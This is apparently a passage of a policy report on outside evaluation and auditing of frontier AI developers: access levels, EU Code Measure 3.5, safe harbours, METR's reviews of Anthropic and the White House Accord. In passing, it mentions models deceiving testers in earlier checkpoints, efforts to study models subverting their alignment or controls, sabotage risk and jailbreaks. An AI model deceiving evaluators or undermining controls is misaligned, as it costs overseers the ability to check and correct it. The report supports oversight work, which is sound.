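Evaluators also need time and information. Charnock and colleagues think that one to three weeks is usually enough to find only obvious weaknesses. They report that evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators with so little time have to reuse existing tests and often cannot repeat a failed run. Evaluators may also misread a result if they don't know the system prompt, since a model might fail to answer because its instructions forbid it.

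Charnock and colleagues combine depth, information and time into three access levels. The lowest, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update. The middle level, with grey-box access, might suit a large jump in ability. The highest might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluators' findings. Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the standards the EU Code uses to define "appropriate" access, which are best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. The AI Office hasn't necessarily adopted this reading, but a shared scale would at least let developers state briefly in a model report what access evaluators had.

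### Versions of a model

A developer's report may draw on four kinds of model version, and a researcher needs the right one for each claim.

- *Base version.* This is the model after its initial training on large amounts of text and before it learns to follow instructions. If a developer reports that it filtered weapons-related material out of the training data, a researcher can test the base version to see whether the knowledge is missing. Base versions answer questions unreliably, so the test usually needs worked examples in the prompt or some fine-tuning.
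- *Intermediate checkpoints.* These show when a behaviour appeared and whether later training removed it. A developer might truthfully report that the final version never deceived its testers, even though earlier checkpoints did so often.
- *Helpful-only version.* Researchers need this to check scores for dangerous capabilities.
- *Released version.* This is the one to test for refusal rates, resistance to jailbreaks and ordinary behaviour.

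External evaluators have mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. With access to checkpoints, outsiders might have noticed the behaviour, but only if they had tested the right checkpoint in a realistic setting. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its agents, which evaluators cannot learn from testing any version of the model.

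A model version's name does not reliably describe how it behaves. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some tests of Llama models as running "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without reporting how often they refused. A researcher with access to such a version can measure its refusal rate and judge how much refusals may have lowered its capability scores.

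### Comparing two versions across two generations

Suppose a developer gives two successive models the same harmful requests and counts how often each one complies.

| | Helpful-only version | Released version | Share of compliance that remains after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 90% | 20% | 22% |
| Second generation | 95% | 15% | 16% |

A researcher who can test only the released versions sees harmful compliance fall from 20% to 15%. The fall could come from better safety training or from a change in the underlying model, and the released versions cannot show which. The helpful-only versions show that the second model complies more often when nothing holds it back, so its safeguards must have improved. If they had removed only the same share of harmful answers as in the first generation, the second released model would have complied with about

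95% × (20 / 90) ≈ 21%

of the requests. The change in the underlying model therefore added about one point, and the better safeguards removed about six. This split is approximate, because safeguards need not remove a constant share.

Now suppose the second helpful-only version had complied with only 50% of the requests, perhaps because the developer had removed dangerous knowledge from the training data. The released versions would still comply with 20% and 15%, but the safeguards would now let through 30% of the harmful answers instead of 22%. The safeguards would have become weaker even though the released model's compliance rate fell.

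The difference also matters for security. In the original example, the second product is safer for ordinary use, but anyone who steals the weights and removes the safety training would have a model that complies 95% of the time. Bowen and colleagues similarly conclude that a model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals may be safe to offer through a monitored interface, but not to publish as weights. A model with weak refusals and no dangerous abilities may be safe to release either way, though its developer needs better safeguards before its next model.

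Filters may account for part of the reduction, so separating their effect from that of safety training requires a third test, of the released weights with the filters off. The rise from 90% to 95% could also mean that the second helpful-only version had fewer leftover refusals rather than more ability, which a researcher could check by reading the answers. Some developers train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time and so have no earlier version without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want these developers to make a helpful-only version for testing.

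### What Measure 3.5 of the EU Code requires

Measure 3.5 is about monitoring a model after release, unlike the Code's separate rule on external evaluation before release. For each systemic risk, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

1. the model's most capable version on the market with regard to that risk;
2. that version's reasoning text, if available;
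3. the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations against that risk, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, along with its reasoning text if available.

An evaluator with this access could measure both figures in one row of the example. Comparing the two rows is harder because the monitoring duty ends when a developer withdraws a model from the market, so an evaluator may be unable to run a new test on the older generation. Measure 3.5 also doesn't mention base versions, intermediate checkpoints or fine-tuning. All the access it guarantees is black-box in Charnock and colleagues' scheme.

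The developer can provide access through an interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications. The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security measures may differ between the three kinds of access, so a company could give many researchers access to the reasoning text but only a few access to the helpful-only version. Samwald and colleagues use the same definition of independence as for testing before release, which includes being free to reach conclusions without the developer's control. But the developer decides who meets its criteria, and the measure gives rejected applicants no way to appeal.

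Developers may access, store and analyse the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. They must not train models on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Developers can still read the test inputs unless secure hardware hides them.

Measure 3.5 also forbids legal or technical retaliation for testing a model or publishing the findings. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and closing the evaluator's account would be technical. The protection has five conditions:

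1. Evaluators do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer expressly permits it.
2. They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They do not deliberately do anything with the access that seriously endangers the public.
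4. They do not use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or others in the supply chain. Disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
5. They follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The developer writes the disclosure procedure in the fifth condition, but the developer normally cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. That is about six weeks, long enough to fix many weaknesses. The developer can delay publication longer only when exceptionally necessary, for example if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Developers could apply this exception too broadly, because almost any working jailbreak raises the risk somewhat. An evaluator could reduce disputes over the exception by publishing the success rate first and the method later.

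The third condition could also cause arguments. A researcher who asks a helpful-only model for steps towards a weapon is doing something that would be dangerous if others did it. A written test plan that both sides accept in advance would make it harder for a company to call the work a breach afterwards.

Developers do not have to provide any of this access for a risk on which they consider the model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This is a weakness when the similarity is in doubt. In the example, the developer would know that its second helpful-only version complied more often, but might judge the difference immaterial. If its benchmark scores had not risen either, it could claim the exemption, and outside evaluators would have no right to access the version they could use to check that judgement.

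### Who has received access

No signatory appears to have named any evaluators it has admitted under Measure 3.5. In August 2026, the AI Office asked developers about external evaluators' access, but it does not seem to have published the answers. It is therefore hard to tell whether the measure has given anyone access they would not otherwise have had.

Most of the known arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic says in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* that it has run a research access programme in select cases since 2022, before it sold Claude commercially. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that independent groups and government institutes still mainly tested versions with the safeguards in place. Access improved during the year, and evaluators sometimes saw a model's reasoning text. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI also told the evaluation group METR that METR's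 findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful reassurance, but it relies on OpenAI's own account of its data.

Government institutes cannot count on continued access either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But on 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

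Over the same weeks, developers promised some outsiders deeper access. OpenAI said it would let outside groups test its models during training, but it had named no partner and set no terms for access (Constantin, 2026). Heads of several companies committed to hosting *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

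OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It will examine training, evaluations and internal deployment, and assess whether a model's reasoning would reveal such attempts. The team's access has agreed limits, which OpenAI will allow Apollo to explain publicly.

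This is much more access than the three days Apollo had with Astra, and it covers stages of development that Measure 3.5 leaves out. It is still less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, while welcoming the choice of assessors. Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access will help readers judge the gap. Without it, a report that found no subversion could look equally reassuring whether the team had seen every training run or a small selection. METR's November review of Anthropic also drew on internal data.

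### Legal protection for good-faith research

Testing a safeguard often means trying to break it, which a company's terms of use may forbid. A researcher without a special agreement who reports a serious flaw could lose an account or face a legal claim. A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people from these consequences if they meet stated conditions.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 included the whistleblower protection but no safe harbour. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also call for targeted safe harbours from legislators and developers. They would protect only evaluators who follow established best practices, and want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for damage. The protection would cover a researcher who tested a model carefully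 and reported its flaws, but not one who used the model to attack a hospital.

Measure 3.5 provides part of this protection in Europe. It appears to cover only evaluators whom a signatory has accepted, so it does little to protect a researcher who finds a flaw through the public interface. It is also a promise by developers, so it cannot prevent a prosecution or a claim by someone else. A statutory safe harbour could protect anyone who meets its conditions, even if the developer had not approved the research. That would matter most for researchers likely to produce unwelcome findings, because companies have the least reason to approve them.

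### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can already request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks and the measures against them. They apply to a national regulator instead of the company. The regulator vets their affiliation with a research organisation, their independence from commercial interests, their funding and their data security. They must also show that they need the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.

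If the researchers qualify, the regulator requests the data from the platform. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, but only if it does not have the data or if access would significantly weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. The platform must then propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides.

Compliance has been slow. The Act entered into force in November 2022, but researchers could not use the procedure for non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Since 2023, the largest platforms have also had to give eligible researchers access to public data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access burdensome, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December, it fined X €120 million for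 three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

This record suggests that a legal right to access does not guarantee access, even where the data is far less sensitive than a helpful-only model. Under the Digital Services Act, a regulator vets the researchers, the law limits a company's reasons for objecting, and the company has a deadline. Measure 3.5 instead lets the developer vet the researchers and set the timetable. The AI Office could borrow the Act's procedure, but it would need stricter security checks. Leaked platform data can harm users' privacy, but a leaked helpful-only model could help attackers anywhere, and nobody could recall it.

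### Objections and possible safeguards

Security is the most serious objection to this access. An evaluator with access to a model's weights could leak them, and even log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and structure. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

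Most useful tests do not require the weights to leave the developer's servers. Researchers can run black-box and many grey-box tests through an interface, and can work on site when they need to see the internals. Charnock and colleagues recommend further controls used in other industries, including background checks, accounts that expire automatically, and records of every file an evaluator opens. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts on such arrangements, including some from frontier developers. No control eliminates the risk, but a developer's own staff already use these versions, so the relevant measure is the risk that a few monitored outsiders add.

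Tiered access can reduce that added risk. Many researchers could use the released version with its reasoning text, a smaller group could test the helpful-only version, and very few would need to examine internals on site. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) applies the same principle to models with downloadable weights. For models that pass a safety threshold but offer clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers could download the weights. Others could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not expose the weights.

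A more practical concern is that outside testing takes up staff time and can delay a release. Standard terms would save developers and evaluators from negotiating each agreement from scratch, and a single contact person could handle requests. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models near or above capability thresholds, so companies could concentrate their effort on those models. Keeping old versions is fairly cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it for a few researchers costs much more, but a developer could do that for only a few scheduled weeks a year.

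The objection that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluations. An evaluator that expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. The reported decisions to withhold models from the UK institute show that even a government body can lose access.

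The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, sets out conditions meant to limit this influence. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the developer. Each developer would host several evaluation organisations and encourage them to report where they disagree. These conditions would make pressure easier to resist and notice, but the developer could still choose which groups to invite back.

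Independent selection would address that problem. The think tank interface has proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators, and the office is working on a way to score their qualifications and independence. The office has a Network of Evaluators, but according to the European Commission, people joined by giving their consent at one of two workshops, so membership does not certify skill. With an accredited list, the AI Office could assign evaluators to each developer and rotate them, and a developer could object only for stated reasons, such as a conflict of interest. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

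Martino Lena also points out that developers make decisions that access to a model will not reveal, such as what counts as conclusive evidence and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without prescribing them. A researcher with the helpful-only version can re-run a test and confirm the published score, but someone has to examine the company's records and question its staff to learn why the developer considered that score acceptable.

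## Outside auditors and what they can confirm

An auditor examines a developer's records and questions its staff. Brundage and colleagues define an *audit* as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

An external evaluator measures what a model does. An auditor may instead check whether the developer ran the tests it described, reported every test it ran, and followed its own safety framework, which may not require prompting the model at all.

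BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains the separate roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard accountants use to check claims that fall outside ordinary financial accounts. One party is responsible for the subject, another measures it, another commissions the check, and a practitioner carries out the check. BABL AI sells AI audits, so it has an interest in promoting the standard, but the division is useful. For most model reports, the developer fills every role except the practitioner's, and often there is no practitioner. The division also implies that a group that ran a test for the developer should not audit that test.

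### The frontier auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's claims and to judge its conduct against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Many in the group work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because it can still cause harm after its model passes every test if its monitoring is poor or staff use a more dangerous model internally. They would need confidential access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance documents and staff. To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial relationships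 and work on standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new role.

The proposal also has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much of an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company. Roughly, they would entitle a reader to these beliefs:

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader could believe |
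|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines a particular system | The claims about that system hold up if the company's information was accurate |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The main claims hold up for the company as a whole, and the auditor has checked more of the facts directly |
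| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Even subtle errors are unlikely, but deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to exclude material deception | The company has not misled the auditor about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

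The audit level greatly affects how well an auditor can detect selective reporting. If a developer tried twenty combinations of prompt and checkpoint and published only the most favorable score, an AAL-1 auditor might see only the runs the company chose to share. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the list of runs was complete, perhaps by checking it against the company's computing records.

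The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party assessments, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A reader who knows that an assessment met the standard can rule out the worst arrangements, but still needs something like the assurance levels to tell a brief review from a deep one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in varying depth. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. METR staff later wrote that their practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

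METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An auditor can find this kind of fault in a report's reasoning without running a test.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any passage from it, but it removed nothing. Such a review can show whether the company's reasoning is sound, but not whether the facts it relies on are true.

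METR's next project involved much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six-member team had nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

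METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed only how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

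*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR, best known for testing models, was therefore working much like an auditor, though without an agreed standard for measuring acceleration.

### The estimate and the August report

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

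Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

*r* = (points per month since October 2025) / (points per month from March 2024 to October 2025)

Its main estimate was *r* = 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year's progress equals about 23 months of progress at the earlier pace. The interval includes uncertainty in each model's score but not uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, *r* ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, or about 13 to 35 months of progress in a year.

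The ratio also depends heavily on the estimated rate for the earlier period. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was 25% higher than the index-based estimate, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. When METR included models from all developers, it got a ratio of 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

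METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed that this judgement was uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait weeks for the training run.

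METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

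This is good evidence of what auditors can add. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, an omission that only someone with both versions could notice. The missing uncertainty also affected a decision about risk. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

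### What the redactions leave readers to check

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them.

A reader of the assessment can check some things and not others:

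| Claim | What a reader can do |
|---|---|
| The August report described the acceleration as less than twofold | Read Anthropic's public report |
| Scores on the index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Examine METR's published analysis and its alternatives, but not re-run the tests on unreleased models |
| The overall acceleration is about twofold | Compare it with the index, but not weigh the redacted evidence |
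| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Mostly rely on METR's judgement |
| Few bottlenecks stand in the way of further acceleration | Rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |

METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR itself relied on records from Anthropic, which could refuse individual requests. It saw a great deal of private information about the company but could not have ruled out deception, though nobody has suggested that Anthropic falsified anything. The work therefore seems closest to what Brundage and colleagues call AAL-2.

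Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed a call for Congress to subpoena the missing evidence. In November, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, declining to provide the unredacted report and accepting that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White also said that the company broadly agreed with the report's conclusions. That agreement has some value because Anthropic has seen all the evidence, but it is not an independent check.

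Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. A government institute could act as a second reviewer by reading METR's full report and publishing a signed statement on whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors applies less to a reader that doesn't build frontier models, although any extra copy could leak.

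### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers companies should have under the accord: internal controls on their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

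It originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
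| Say which technical safety controls it plans to introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene its independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards for the controls the auditors will assess. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could meet every deadline and still have no audit findings by the end of 2027.

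The findings also might not be comparable across companies, because the December commitment is to *internal* standards, and each company could write its own. Suppose company A's standard requires staff to investigate serious alerts about its agents within an hour, while company B's allows five days. A misses its limit on 3 of 100 alerts, taking two hours on each, and B takes four days on all 100 of its alerts. A truthful auditor would report that A broke its standard and B met its own, although A responded far faster. A common standard would solve this problem, as would a requirement to report response times alongside the verdict.

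The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so a common standard may follow. For now, the accord's auditors report to a board committee. Nothing in the four layers or the December commitments requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings, so even if the auditors are excellent, the public might learn only their names.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualification rules, but the objection accurately describes the accord's terms. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover a group that runs a few tests and never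 examines the developer's controls.

### California's proposal for resident auditors

California legislators removed a yearly audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. In December 2026, lawmakers returned to the subject with a bill that would place independent safety auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Unlike the accord, a statute could bind companies that don't want to take part.

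A resident auditor could see test runs as they happen instead of reconstructing them from records months later, so a company would find it much harder to hide an unfavourable run. The auditor could also examine models that the company uses internally and never releases. But an auditor who shares an office with a safety team for years may come to trust it too readily, so regular rotation would be sensible. The bill would make companies easier to compare if it also gave every auditor the same questions and required a public answer to each.

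### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Like external evaluators, auditors depend on developers for access, and many would also depend on them for money. Payment is also a problem in financial auditing, where companies pay the firms that audit their accounts. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from the energy company Enron for other services than for auditing. It approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

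Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors appoints them. The auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and the partner in charge must be replaced after five years. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be able to revoke accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

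The accord's independent board committee resembles the one in financial auditing, but its stated role is to receive reports and oversee remediation. Letting it also choose the auditor would be an easy improvement, because managers would no longer choose who reviews their work.

Some auditors avoid the payment problem by refusing developers' money. AVERI, Brundage's institute, takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives but accepts credits for using their models, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR reported in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donations on this scale can support a few organisations, but perhaps not regular audits of a whole industry. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, initially convened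 by the Frontier Model Forum. This would weaken the financial link between a developer and its auditor. But the forum is an association of developers, so people outside the industry should control the money and assign the auditors.

Auditors' dependence on developers for access is harder to remove than their dependence on developers for money. METR's record is mildly reassuring, because it published its criticism of the February report in May and still received much deeper access later in the year. But one company's conduct over a few months is weak evidence, and no law required Anthropic to keep granting access.

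### Whether enough people can do the work

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (July 2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends professional associations that vet applicants, publish membership lists, investigate complaints and remove members who break the rules. Accountancy has had such bodies for over a century, but AI auditing has no equivalent yet, and frontier AI companies are already hiring auditors.

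Audits may need fewer people than the objection suggests. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks for one question at one company. If each of the accord's six companies needed four such investigations a year, one for each of Brundage and colleagues' categories of risk, the total would be about 660 person-weeks, or 14 people working full-time. The estimate is rough because some questions will be harder and higher assurance levels will take much longer. Still, a shortage of people looks like a poor reason to delay audits of the six largest developers, though it looks like a better reason not to require audits of every company that uses AI.

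Audits are limited more by a shortage of skills than by a shortage of hours. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and fail, while assurance professionals know how to test controls and evidence. Neither background is enough for every part of an audit, so mixed teams are the obvious answer. These teams also need good security, because an auditor of several developers holds confidential information from all of them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

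### False assurance

A company can advertise a favourable audit even if the auditors examined very little. Jurkovic and colleagues' review and METR's November assessment both carry METR's name and concern the same company, but the first team read a report and the second spent eleven weeks with internal data. METR explained this difference at the top of each document, but a customer who sees only "reviewed by METR" would not know about it. Developers should therefore state an audit's scope and assurance level whenever they cite it.

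Professional oversight does not guarantee good audits either. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, financial auditors had these failures despite detailed standards, long experience and a regulator, all of which AI auditing still lacks. Failures in AI audits would also be harder to discover because nobody inspects the auditors' files.

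An audit's conclusions can also become outdated. If a company is improving its models twice as fast as before, an opinion formed in October may no longer hold by spring. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. This is similar to the obsolescence criterion in audit cards.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Financial auditors can check a company's figures against common accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for a claim that the risk of sabotage is very low. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge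 both the company and the investigators.

Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR's own assessment fell well short of that ideal because of the redactions. Brundage and colleagues expect this to be common because many details are legitimately confidential, which is their main reason for wanting auditors. The disagreement matters less for narrow factual claims. Even without a settled science of AI risk, an auditor can already confirm that a developer tested the version it named, reported every run, and gave its board and the public the same risk estimate.
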